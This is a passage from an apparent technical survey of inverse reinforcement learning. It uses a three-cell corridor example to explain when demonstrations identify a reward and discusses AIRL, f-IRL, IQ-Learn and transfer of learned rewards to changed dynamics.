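An extra assumption can remove the free numbers. The classic choice is to fix the reward of one action in every state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a more general condition from van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in which some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. This gives one equation per state, which is just enough to fix v. But the result depends heavily on the assumption. If the observer of the corridor assumes that flipping a coin earns zero on average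 in each cell, the observer infers rewards of about 0.25, 0.82 and 0.56 for going right in cells 1, 2 and 3, and the same amounts with a minus sign for going left, even though the expert has no preference between directions.

### Transition rewards are looser still

Transition rewards can vary in the same way as state-action rewards, and also by S'-redistribution, as in the slippery-floor example. Skalse and colleagues prove that these two kinds of variation account for all the ambiguity, for both the Boltzmann expert and the soft-optimal policy.

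Suppose every move in the corridor fails one time in five and leaves the agent where it was. The two state-action pairs that push against a wall still have one outcome each, but the other four now have two each, which makes ten possible transitions. The policy still provides three independent facts, so seven numbers stay free. With state-action rewards, the same data would leave only three free. This restriction removes the other four by assuming that the expert's reward for an action doesn't depend on its outcome, which may be false.

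### When state-only rewards are identifiable

If the reward depends only on the state, the formula for r(s,a) has to give the same number for every action in that state. Comparing each action with some reference action a₀ gives

log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = γ(E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,a₀]).

There are |S|(|A| − 1) of these linear equations and only |S| unknowns. In the corridor, with going left as the reference, they are:

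- in cell 1, 0.71 = 0.9 (v₂ − v₁)
- in cell 2, 1.74 = 0.9 (v₃ − v₁)
- in cell 3, 1.03 = 0.9 (v₃ − v₂).

The left-hand sides are the log-odds of going right, which the observer can get by counting. The solution is v₂ = v₁ + 0.792 and v₃ = v₁ + 1.936, which leaves only v₁ free. Setting v₁ to 0 gives the reward (−1.11, −1.11, −0.11), and setting it to 11.12 gives (0, 0, 1). Every choice of v₁ makes the reward in cell 3 exactly 1 higher than in the other two cells, so the demonstrations determine the reward up to an additive constant.

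The three equations contain only two unknown differences, so the extra equation can serve as a check. For any state-only reward, the log-odds in cells 1 and 3 must add up to the log-odds in cell 2, as they do here: 0.71 + 1.03 = 1.74. If each step left also reduced the expert's reward by 0.5, the sum would exceed the log-odds in cell 2 by 0.5, and the observer would know that no state-only reward fits. Passing the check does not prove that the reward is state-only. All three tables above pass because they produce the same behaviour, but two of them depend on the action.

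When no state-only reward fits exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares fit, which in some sense makes the reward depend as little as possible on actions.

Whether the equations determine v depends on the dynamics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* states that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when only constant shaping functions turn one state-only reward into another.

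### States that alternate

The corridor fails this condition if an agent that pushes against a wall bounces back into cell 2. Every move from cell 1 or cell 3 then ends in cell 2, and every move from cell 2 ends in cell 1 or cell 3, so the agent alternates between the middle and the ends whatever it does.

Adding c to the reward in cells 1 and 3 and subtracting c/γ from the reward in cell 2 doesn't change the expert's behaviour. An agent that starts at one end gains c and then loses γ × c/γ = c on the next step, and the later changes cancel in pairs the same way. An agent that starts in the middle first loses c/γ, and the changes after that cancel. The agent's actions don't affect either total. For c = 9, the reward (0, 0, 1) becomes (9, −10, 10).

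The equations show the same gap. In cells 1 and 3, both actions lead to cell 2, so the expert has no reason to prefer one, and its choices there give no information about the reward. Its choices in cell 2 show that cell 3 is worth 1 more than cell 1, but not how cell 2 compares with either of them.

The error matters if someone puts the old walls back. In the original corridor, an agent with the reward (9, −10, 10) that starts in cell 1 can stay there and collect 90 in total, or walk to cell 3 and collect 9 − 9 + 81 = 81. So it stays in cell 1 forever, although the expert wanted cell 3.

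To test whether this can happen, Cao and colleagues link two states if an agent can reach both in one step from the same state, perhaps by different actions. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A and C are also linked. In the original corridor, an agent in cell 1 can end up in cell 1 or 2, which links those two cells, and an agent in cell 3 can end up in cell 2 or 3, which links all three. With the bouncing walls, cells 1 and 3 form one group and cell 2 is on its own. When the dynamics are deterministic, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states form a single group. Fu, Luo and Levine gave a similar condition in their 2018 work on adversarial IRL, but Cao and colleagues found its treatment of actions imprecise.

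With random dynamics, demonstrations can determine the reward only if the expert also has enough control over the next state. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which every action leads to a uniformly random state. All the states are linked, but an expert who values one state 10 points above the rest behaves just like an expert who values them all equally, because neither can influence where it goes. The condition of Cao and colleagues still works if, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities is at least the number of possible next states.

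A corridor can also meet the condition and still make the reward very hard to estimate. Suppose the walls bounce the agent back, except that pushing left in cell 1 leaves it there one time in a hundred. Cell 2 now has a link to cell 1, so the reward is identifiable in principle. But the log-odds in cell 1 equal 0.9 × 0.01 × (v₂ − v₁), so the observer has to divide them by 0.009 to recover v₂ − v₁. After 1,600 visits to cell 1, the log-odds have a standard error of about 0.05, so v₂ − v₁ has one of about 5.6. In the original corridor, the same number of visits gives v₂ − v₁ a standard error of about 0.06.

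### Deadlines

Kim and colleagues studied an expert who makes a fixed number of decisions and then stops. The expert's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches, even though its reward stays the same. From these changes, an observer can identify state-action rewards as well.

Suppose an expert starts in cell 1, makes three moves and receives no reward afterwards. On the last move, only the immediate reward matters, so its log-odds of going right in each cell equal the reward for going right minus the reward for going left. On the second move, the log-odds also depend on the value of the cells it could reach. If the observer subtracts the last-move log-odds in a cell from the second-move log-odds in the same cell, the immediate rewards cancel, leaving 0.9 times the difference in value between the two cells the expert could move to. The observer can do this in cells 1 and 2, and combining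 the results with the last-move log-odds gives all six rewards up to a constant.

This requires many short recordings, an observer who knows when the expert expected to stop, and a reward that stays the same from step to step. If the reward may vary over time, v can again be chosen freely, with a new set of numbers for each step.

Kim and colleagues describe the possible paths with a graph that has one node for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. In deterministic environments with one starting state, demonstrations always determine the total reward of each path, up to a constant. To divide these totals into rewards for single steps, the observer needs a sufficiently varied set of paths.

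An important property is that the agent could be at any node after some fixed number of steps. Cao and colleagues prove that a condition of this kind on the states is necessary for the reward to be identifiable. They also show that the reward is identifiable in a simple case, when the dynamics are deterministic, the agent can stay in its starting state, and the number of moves is at least one more than it takes to reach the farthest state. The farthest cell in the corridor is two moves away, so three moves are enough. With the bouncing walls, no number of moves is enough, because the agent can never reach both cell 2 and one of the ends in the same number of steps. The reward can then shift between the two groups as before.

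### Several experts or several environments

Without a deadline, the observer can get the missing information by watching how the same preferences lead to behaviour under different conditions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin and Singh, considers an expert who acts optimally and a learner who may choose the environments. By choosing suitable ones, the learner can identify a state-only reward up to scale and an added constant. The scale remains unknown because an optimal expert makes no mistakes whose frequency could reveal it. The result excludes constant rewards, which behaviour can never rule out.

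For soft-optimal experts, two environments are often enough, even for state-action rewards. Each expert has its own unknown values, v¹ and v², but the reward is the same:

log π¹(a|s) + v¹(s) − γ₁E₁[v¹(s')] = log π²(a|s) + v²(s) − γ₂E₂[v²(s')].

This gives |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns them into a test that a computer can run before anyone collects demonstrations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

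The two experts may even share an environment and differ only in patience. An expert with γ = 0 goes left and right equally often in every cell under the true reward (0, 0, 1). Under the reward in the first column of the earlier table, it goes right 67%, 85% and 74% of the time, exactly like the patient expert. This expert's behaviour therefore distinguishes the two rewards, which the patient expert's behaviour alone could not do.

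Demonstrations under two discount factors identify a state-action reward under the same condition on the dynamics that lets a single expert's demonstrations identify a state-only reward. The original corridor meets this condition, but the corridor with bouncing walls doesn't.

In a grid of 100 cells, Rolland and colleagues recovered an action-dependent reward, up to a constant, from two experts who faced different amounts of random movement. They also recovered it from two experts with different discount factors. Both tests used the exact dynamics. Small errors in estimated dynamics can change the rank of the matrix used to check whether the reward is recoverable, so the researchers also give a safety margin that the estimated matrix must meet.

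Some rewards cannot be identified however many experts the observer watches. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes by itself. If an expert enjoys sunshine, the enjoyment adds the same amount to the value of every plan, so it doesn't affect the expert's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that any such variable, one whose future depends only on its own past, makes an unrestricted reward unidentifiable. These variables are common in economics. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates, the matrix for two experts had rank 552, below the 799 required for identification.

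Restricting the reward to known features solved the problem in that model. The true reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment. Once the learner assumed this form, the rank test showed that the weights were exactly identifiable. The additive constant was also determined, because a weighted sum of the three features cannot equal a nonzero constant. As the weather example explains, the restriction works because such a sum cannot include a separate preference for good times. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also relies on assumptions about the reward's form, namely sparsity and low rank.

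### What new dynamics require

An observer who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment can ignore most of this ambiguity. It matters when the reward has to work in a different environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied when every reward that fits the demonstrations also leads to the right behaviour under all dynamics close to the original ones. They proved, for soft-optimal experts and some others, that this happens only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant. Determining it up to potential shaping is not enough. Their theorem also allows the safety limits to change.

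This is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, under which shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the dynamics. Their shaping term, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), depends on the state s' that the agent actually reaches. A state-action reward contains only the average of Φ(s') under the old dynamics. Like any folded reward, it goes out of date when the dynamics change, and the terms no longer cancel. An unrestricted state-action reward learned in one environment is therefore not guaranteed to work in neighbouring ones, however many demonstrations there are.

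The requirement is strict because it covers every small change in the dynamics. Rolland and colleagues require only the right behaviour in one particular new environment. They test whether watching an expert there would narrow down the reward any further. If it wouldn't, every reward that fits the old demonstrations is safe to use in the new environment.

Rolland and colleagues tried this on a grid with wind, where the reward is never fully identifiable. Experts under four different wind distributions were enough to predict optimal behaviour under others, and a fifth expert added nothing. They suspect that the number four reflects how many values the wind can take. For the investing firm, two experts who faced mild fluctuations were enough to predict behaviour under much larger ones.

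*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly settles for less than exact recovery in games where one agent responds to another. Exact recovery from one fixed pair of policies is impossible when the corresponding linear system has no inverse, so the paper seeks a reward that leads to approximately the same responses. Even this can be impossible with a single pair.

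## State-only rewards and environments whose dynamics change

Suppose the agent in the corridor moves by pressing one of two buttons, labelled left and right. An observer infers a reward from the agent's behaviour and wants to use that reward in a second corridor, where the left button moves the agent right and the right button moves it left. The true reward, 1 for each step in cell 3, still works there. An agent that optimises it learns to press left and, starting from cell 1, collects 8.1, as before.

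Other rewards explain the expert's behavior just as well in the first corridor but fail in the second. One is the advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), which compares an action's value with the optimal policy's value in that state. Under the true reward, the advantage of pressing right is 0 in every cell, and the advantage of pressing left is −0.81, −1.71 and −0.9 in cells 1, 2 and 3. An agent rewarded with these numbers always presses right, because that avoids the penalties. With the wires crossed it still presses right, which now takes it to cell 1 and keeps it there.

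The advantage is the true reward plus potential shaping with Φ = V*, averaged over next states. Like any folded reward, it encodes where each action led under the original dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced the term "disentangled" for rewards that avoid this problem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A learned reward is disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every member of the set. The advantage meets this definition for the original corridor alone, but not for a set that also includes the corridor with crossed wires.

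Fu, Luo and Levine point out on their project page that researchers usually test a learned reward in the environment where it was learned. The three compare this to testing on the training set. But a robot might learn in a laboratory and then have to work in a home.

### Adversarial IRL

Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a policy against a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a step came from the expert rather than the policy. The policy improves by making its steps harder to tell apart from the expert's. Once the policy succeeds, the discriminator's best estimate is 0.5 for every step, so the discriminator is of no use as a reward.

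AIRL puts a reward inside the discriminator:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

π is the learner's own policy, so the learner has to learn only f. In each round, it runs the policy, trains the discriminator to separate the policy's steps from the expert's, and improves the policy using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises f plus entropy, as a soft-optimal policy does.

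When the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, which requires exp f(s,a) to equal the expert's action probability. So f converges to log π(a|s), which for a soft-optimal expert is the soft advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). In cell 2 of the corridor, f would be −1.90 for left and −0.16 for right. An agent that optimises these log-probabilities with the wires crossed also ends up in cell 1. Plain AIRL can therefore imitate an expert well and still learn a reward that fails in a new environment.

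To separate the reward from the shaping, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

In a deterministic environment, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), so g can represent the true reward and h the value function. In cell 2 of the corridor, g and h must satisfy −0.16 = g(2) + 0.9h(3) − h(2) for right and −1.90 = g(2) + 0.9h(1) − h(2) for left. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1.74 = 0.9(h(3) − h(1)), one of the equations that identified a state-only reward from the expert's log-odds. AIRL looks for a solution to the same equations by gradient descent, without knowing the dynamics. In the corridor, the solution for g is (0, 0, 1) plus a constant. The learner then discards h and uses only g in the new environment.

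The split into g and h helps only because g cannot depend on the action. If it could, g(s,a) = log π(a|s) with h = 0 would satisfy the equations equally well, and the learner would recover the advantage again. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about economics, where the split has no unique solution if rewards depend on the action.

### Two theorems about disentangled rewards

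The first theorem of Fu and colleagues gives conditions under which a state-only reward is safe to transfer. Suppose the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state and lead to the same soft-optimal policy in the training environment. If that environment also satisfies a decomposability condition, the learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

The decomposability condition links two states if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, as the test of Cao and colleagues does. It requires these links to connect all the states into a single group. The original corridor meets this condition, but the corridor with bouncing walls does not.

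The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy have Q-values that differ only by some function u(s) of the state. This means that the learned reward r' must satisfy

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[u(s')] − u(s)

for every action. Neither reward depends on the action, so E[u(s')] must be the same whichever button the agent presses. In cell 1, the buttons lead to cells 1 and 2, so u(1) = u(2). In cell 3, they lead to cells 2 and 3, so u(2) = u(3). That makes u constant, and r' equals r plus a constant.

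Fu and colleagues conclude more generally that all states that can follow s must have the same u. This is correct for deterministic dynamics. With random dynamics, only the averages of u have to agree, and they can agree even when u varies, as in the uniformly random environment of Kim and colleagues.

In their second theorem, Fu and colleagues prove a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. Their proof uses an environment with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. It earns 1 in A and loses 1 in B, so it should keep choosing a. A reward that instead pays 1 for choosing a in S and −1 for choosing b leads to the same behaviour. But if the two actions swap destinations, an agent following this second reward still chooses a, so it keeps going to B.

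As stated, the theorem does not hold for every expert. If an expert cares about actions, for example because a button is stiff, the true reward depends on the action. That reward is still disentangled for all dynamics, because a reward identical to the true one gives the same optimal policy under any dynamics. The appendix rules out this case by assuming that the true reward is state-only, but the main text omits this assumption from the theorem.

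Even with that assumption, the theorem is stated too broadly, because it also excludes rewards that depend on the next state. The reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on the next state, yet by the shaping theorem it has the same optimal policy as r(s) under any dynamics. In the corridor, with Φ = V*, an agent in cell 2 gets 0 for arriving in cell 3 and −1.71 for arriving in cell 1. These rewards still lead it to cell 3 after someone crosses the wires, because they depend on where the agent arrives, not on which button it pressed.

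A narrower version of the theorem does hold. If the true reward is state-only and the learned reward may depend on the state and the action, but not on the next state, then only a state-only reward is disentangled for all dynamics. In a corridor where both buttons do the same thing, an agent with the true reward has no reason to prefer either button, so the learned reward must be the same for both in every state.

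The theorem therefore gives a good reason to use a state-only reward when the expert cares only about states, but it does not establish whether that condition holds.

### Experiments with moved walls and disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on environments with 16 states, four actions and random transition probabilities. The true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state. State-only AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped version of the true reward instead.

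They then ran two transfer tests with continuous movement. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going around a wall, on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, learned to run forwards. For the test, they shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a very different gait.

For each IRL method, they learned a reward in the training environment and used it to train a new policy in the test environment. GAIL has no reward to transfer, so they transferred its policy directly. The table gives mean scores over five runs, and higher is better. It also includes GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps.

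| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy transferred | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training with the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. The state-action reward encouraged the point to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked. The ant with the state-only reward turned around and crawled on its two working legs, while every other method that learned from demonstrations failed to move it forward. But its score was only 41% of the score with the true reward.

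The comparison between the two versions of AIRL is the most informative, since they differ only in what the reward may depend on. GAN-GCL performed badly even in the training environments, and its results show that a state-only reward doesn't fix an algorithm that learns poorly.

Restricting the reward to states lowered AIRL's scores when the environment was the same in training and testing. On a standard running task called half-cheetah, state-only AIRL scored 891.9, while the state-action version scored 1,839.8 and the expert 1,811.2. The drops on three other tasks were smaller.

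### Matching states without an adversary

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) drops the second network, h, that AIRL needs to absorb the shaping. It compares how often the expert and a soft-optimal agent visit each state, and changes a state-only reward to bring the two distributions closer. It uses the states the expert visited but not the actions the expert took, so a camera that records only the expert's cell would be enough.

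In one version of the method, the learner trains a soft-optimal agent on the current reward and records its trajectories. It gives each trajectory a score, which is high if the trajectory passes through states that the expert visits more often than the agent does. The learner then raises the reward of states common in high-scoring trajectories, lowers the reward of states common in low-scoring ones, and repeats these steps with the new reward.

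Ni and colleagues designed the method to learn a reward that can train a new agent from scratch. They argue that adversarial methods often fail to do this because the reward keeps changing along with the policy. Fu and colleagues had noticed a similar problem, in which a learned reward could lose the signal it had given an earlier policy. They reduced this by also training the discriminator on steps from the previous 20 rounds.

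On the ant with disabled legs, the f-IRL reward led to a score of 141.1, and an older maximum-entropy method, also with a state-only reward, got 145.5. The paper lists 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward, the same numbers Fu and colleagues reported, so this was probably not a fresh comparison. It also lists −29.9 for GAIL, which is the earlier paper's score for the maze, not the ant. The small differences between the three IRL methods are hard to interpret, but all three used state-only rewards and got the ant moving.

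The f-IRL results also suggest that state-only rewards can do well on half-cheetah, where f-IRL reached 93% to 98% of the expert's score, depending on the version and the number of demonstrations. So the performance loss that Fu and colleagues saw probably came more from how AIRL trained than from the form of the reward.

Later work still tests new algorithms on transfer and state-only rewards. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) tests both and uses the f-IRL demonstrations for its locomotion tasks.

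### Entropy and the choice of training algorithm

Ni and colleagues ran AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds its own entropy bonus, in place of the original policy-training algorithm. Even after a lot of tuning, AIRL reached at most 1% of the expert's score on three of four tasks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that AIRL with SAC can imitate experts almost perfectly if the policy gets several updates for each discriminator update. But the rewards it learned transferred badly.

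They attribute this to an extra term that SAC leaves in the reward. If the expert maximises reward alone, and the learner's agent also maximises entropy with weight α, the recovered reward includes γα E[log π(a'|s')], where π is the expert's policy. This term depends on how the expert behaved in the training environment, so the reward shouldn't include it in a new environment.

The problem Zhang and colleagues describe arises only when the learner assumes a different kind of expert from the real one. They say that Fu and colleagues used the standard equation for Q-values, without entropy, but the proof in the AIRL paper uses the soft version for both the expert and the learner, so the entropy terms cancel. The problem may also have a simpler cause, since AIRL's policy reward, f − log π, already includes an entropy bonus and SAC adds another.

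Whatever the cause, their proposed fix worked in simulation. They learned the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), without the extra entropy term, and then used SAC to train a policy in the new environment. They tested this on three pairs of mazes and two altered ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. In all five cases, the resulting policy performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while policies trained on rewards learned with SAC did poorly. Designers who want a reward to transfer therefore have to choose both its inputs and the training algorithm carefully.

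Zhang and colleagues also propose replacing the decomposability condition with the requirement that P − I have rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. In their counterexample to the older condition, the middle of three states leads to each of the three with probability 1/3, and each outer state leads only to itself. All three states are linked, but the rank of P − I is 1 instead of the required 2.

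The new condition averages over the expert's actions and so loses the comparison between them. In the paper's example, three different buttons lead from the middle state to the three states. An expert who presses them equally often reveals that the three states are equally valuable, and the reward is identifiable. If every button instead leads to a random state, nothing about the reward can be learned from the expert's choices. The matrix P is the same in both cases, so the condition cannot distinguish them. The condition is also not sufficient, because the corridor with bouncing walls satisfies it even though demonstrations there cannot determine the reward.

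### Random dynamics

AIRL's guarantee that g equals the true reward assumes deterministic dynamics. If pressing right in cell 2 sometimes moves the agent to cell 3 and sometimes leaves it in place, the guarantee can fail. When the policy matches the expert, the optimal discriminator requires f to equal log π(right|2) for both outcomes, because the action is the same. But f contains γh(s'), so it can have the same value for both only if h(2) = h(3). If cell 3 is worth 1 more than cell 2, using the true values for h makes f differ by 0.9 between the two outcomes. It then can't equal log π(right|2) for both, so training produces a compromise.

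Fu and colleagues respond that f is then an estimate of the advantage from a single outcome, which is correct on average. It is also somewhat reassuring that state-only AIRL recovered the reward in their small random environments, where transitions appear, from the description, to have been random. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the split as approximate when transitions are random. The theory gives no bound on the error, which is a reason for caution in very noisy environments.

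### When the expert's environment differs from the learner's

In the transfer tests above, the learner inferred a reward in the expert's environment and then used it in another. Sometimes the learner never has access to the expert's environment. For example, a self-driving car might have to learn from demonstrations in a car with different brakes. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that sees how often the expert visits each state and tries to match those frequencies under its own dynamics.

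Some inverse reinforcement learning methods use state-only rewards because the best action for reaching a goal depends on the dynamics. A learner whose dynamics differ from the expert's should therefore match the states the expert visits rather than copy its actions. For example, if the learner's left and right controls are swapped in a grid, it can visit exactly the same cells as the expert by pressing left where the expert pressed right.

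More generally, they prove a limit on how much the mismatch can cost. Compared with a learner whose expert acted under the learner's own dynamics, the loss in value is at most

γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × d.

R_max is the largest absolute reward, and d is the largest summed difference between the two sets of transition probabilities for any state and action. In the corridor, the bound is 90d. If the learner's buttons fail once in 100 presses, d is 0.02 and the loss is at most 1.8, out of a possible 10. If they fail more than about 5.6% of the time, the bound exceeds 10 and is uninformative. For crossed wires the bound is 180, even though the actual loss is zero. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, but only in the worst case.

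Matching the expert's visits can also be impossible. If the expert stays in cell 3 but the walls in the learner's environment bounce the learner back to cell 2, no policy can reproduce those visits. The paper gives a rank test that detects such cases.

To make the learner less sensitive to the mismatch, Viano and colleagues train it against an opponent that takes control for a fraction 1 − α of the time. This prepares the policy for the worst dynamics within a distance 2(1 − α) of the learner's own. In their experiments, the resulting policies were more robust than those of the standard method. The state-only reward keeps the learner from copying actions that no longer make sense, while the opponent guards against errors in the learner's model of what its actions do.

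### Costs that belong to actions

An action's value depends on the dynamics, but its cost may not. Suppose the left button in the corridor is stiff and each press costs the agent 1.5. In the original corridor, an optimal expert always presses right and never incurs this cost, so the state-only reward (0, 0, 1) explains its behaviour perfectly.

After someone crosses the wires, the agent has to press the stiff button to reach cell 3 and keep pressing it to stay there. Each step in cell 3 gains it 1 and loses it 1.5. Starting from cell 1, this plan is worth 8.1 − 15 = −6.9, so the agent would do better to press right and stay in cell 1, for a total of 0. An agent that maximises the state-only reward still goes to cell 3. The advantage, which failed in the earlier example, now gives the right behaviour.

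The observer cannot tell from an optimal expert's demonstrations which of the two situations it is in. A noisy expert would occasionally press left, and its log-odds would then fail the consistency check for state-only rewards. The observer would then know there was a problem, but not how to separate the penalty for pressing the button from the value of the cells.

How serious the objection is depends on the application. In economics, people's choices usually have costs of their own, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes that AIRL's assumptions rarely hold there. For a robot that has to reach a place, effort may matter much less than arriving. A designer can also add the last action to the state if the recordings include it.

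### Watching the expert under several dynamics

Rolland and colleagues studied another option, which lets the reward depend on actions and uses demonstrations from more than one environment. Two environments are enough for the corridor. If a soft-optimal expert dislikes the left button, it presses that button less often under either wiring. If it likes cell 3, it presses right more often with the original wiring and left more often with the crossed wiring. Demonstrations from both corridors determine all six state-action rewards up to a constant.

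In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which environments a learner should choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics lab, for instance, can easily change an object's weight or friction, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin et al. assume that the expert is soft-optimal with a known amount of noise, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions.

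For each available environment, their method calculates how much the expert's policy would change if the reward weights changed slightly. If a change in the weights would leave the policy the same, as potential shaping does, demonstrations in that environment cannot reveal the change. The method adds up this information over the demonstrations so far, then picks the environment that would reveal most about what is still uncertain. The calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward, so the learner first cycles through all the environments to get one.

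They measure the largest loss that the learned reward causes in any of the available environments, rather than requiring exactly the same optimal policy. After the initial phase, their bound on this loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, as long as the learner doesn't take too many at once from the same environment. The rate doesn't depend on the number of available environments. In an environment outside this set, some error may remain however much data the learner collects, because the available environments might not reveal the part of the reward that matters there.

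Their first experiment used random environments with 20 states and five actions. The researchers trained each learner on 100 demonstrations, either from a set of ten environments or from one of them, and tested it on 1,000 new environments. The table shows the largest loss over the new environments, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set. In one kind, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two environments, while in the other some pairs of environments were much more alike than others.

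| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after cycling | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Most of the improvement in the evenly diverse set came from seeing several environments instead of one, while choosing them carefully mattered more in the unevenly diverse set. IRL in a single environment, with an unrestricted state-action reward, did worse than copying the expert's behaviour. The experiment did not include a learner with a state-only reward, so it does not show how restricting the reward to states compares with learning from several environments.

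In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When such a maze is otherwise open, a soft-optimal expert moves at random, which shows that it has no preference among the cells it can reach. Active choice from the start did best in both experiments, although the guarantee covers only the version that cycles first. All the test environments were small enough for exact calculation, and it is not yet known how well the method works for a robot with cameras.

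These methods assume that the expert's goal stays the same. A state-only reward for cell 3, for example, works with either wiring of the buttons but is wrong once the expert wants to be in cell 1. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, consider tasks where both the goal and the dynamics change. They train one network to represent the dynamics and another to represent the goal, so that a reward can combine a familiar goal with familiar dynamics even if the learner has never seen the two together. In simulated control and robotics tasks, their method transferred better than earlier ones, though it still needed limited supervision in the new setting.

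## Learning rewards that depend on actions or next states

State-only rewards help with transfer, but they cannot reproduce every pattern of behaviour. State-action rewards can reproduce any policy π that gives every action some probability, since the reward log π(a|s) makes that policy soft-optimal. They also make the learning problem easier, because each one corresponds to exactly one table of Q-values.

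### Reading the reward off the Q-values

For a soft-optimal expert, the reward determines the Q-values through Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a). The same equation also works backwards:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')].

This is the inverse soft Bellman relation. Any table of Q-values, even one filled with arbitrary numbers, corresponds to exactly one reward function, and vice versa. In the corridor, the expert's Q-value for going right in cell 3 is 12.75. The move leads back to cell 3, whose discounted value is 0.9 × 13.05 = 11.75, so the reward is 12.75 − 11.75 = 1.

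The Q-values also give the policy, exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). A learner therefore needs only one function instead of a reward and a policy that it trains against each other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, built a method on this. It looks for the Q-values that maximise

E[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)].

The first average is over the expert's steps, and the expression inside φ is the reward that Q implies. The second is over starting states, and is the highest total of reward and entropy that any policy could achieve under that reward. So the objective favours rewards under which the expert does nearly as well as possible. The function φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), one of several options, penalises large rewards.

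The penalty affects which of the rewards that fit the expert the method picks. Without it, the objective reduces to the average of Q(s,a) − V(s) over the expert's steps, which is the average log-probability of the expert's actions, so every reward that fits the expert gets the same score. With a very weak penalty (a large α), the method picks the fitting reward with the smallest average square on the expert's steps. For an expert who starts in cell 1 of the corridor, that reward fits the behaviour perfectly but is not the true reward. It is 0.34 for going right in cell 3 and −0.94 for going left in cell 2.

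IQ-Learn imitates very well. From one demonstration of a simulated humanoid, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On a hopping task, its rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But Garg and colleagues measured that correlation without changing the dynamics, and they acknowledge that the rewards depend on the dynamics and do not transfer easily. If the corridor's buttons are crossed, an agent that starts in cell 1 and maximises the reward above stays in cell 1.

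Garg and colleagues also compute a reward for each transition, r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) − γV(s'). Its average over next states is the correct r(s,a), but the rewards for individual transitions may not reflect which outcome the expert prefers. Suppose going right from cell 2 sometimes fails and leaves the agent in cell 2, and V is 1 higher in cell 3 than in cell 2. Q(2,right) is the same for both outcomes, so with γ = 0.9 the formula gives the failure a reward 0.9 higher than the success.

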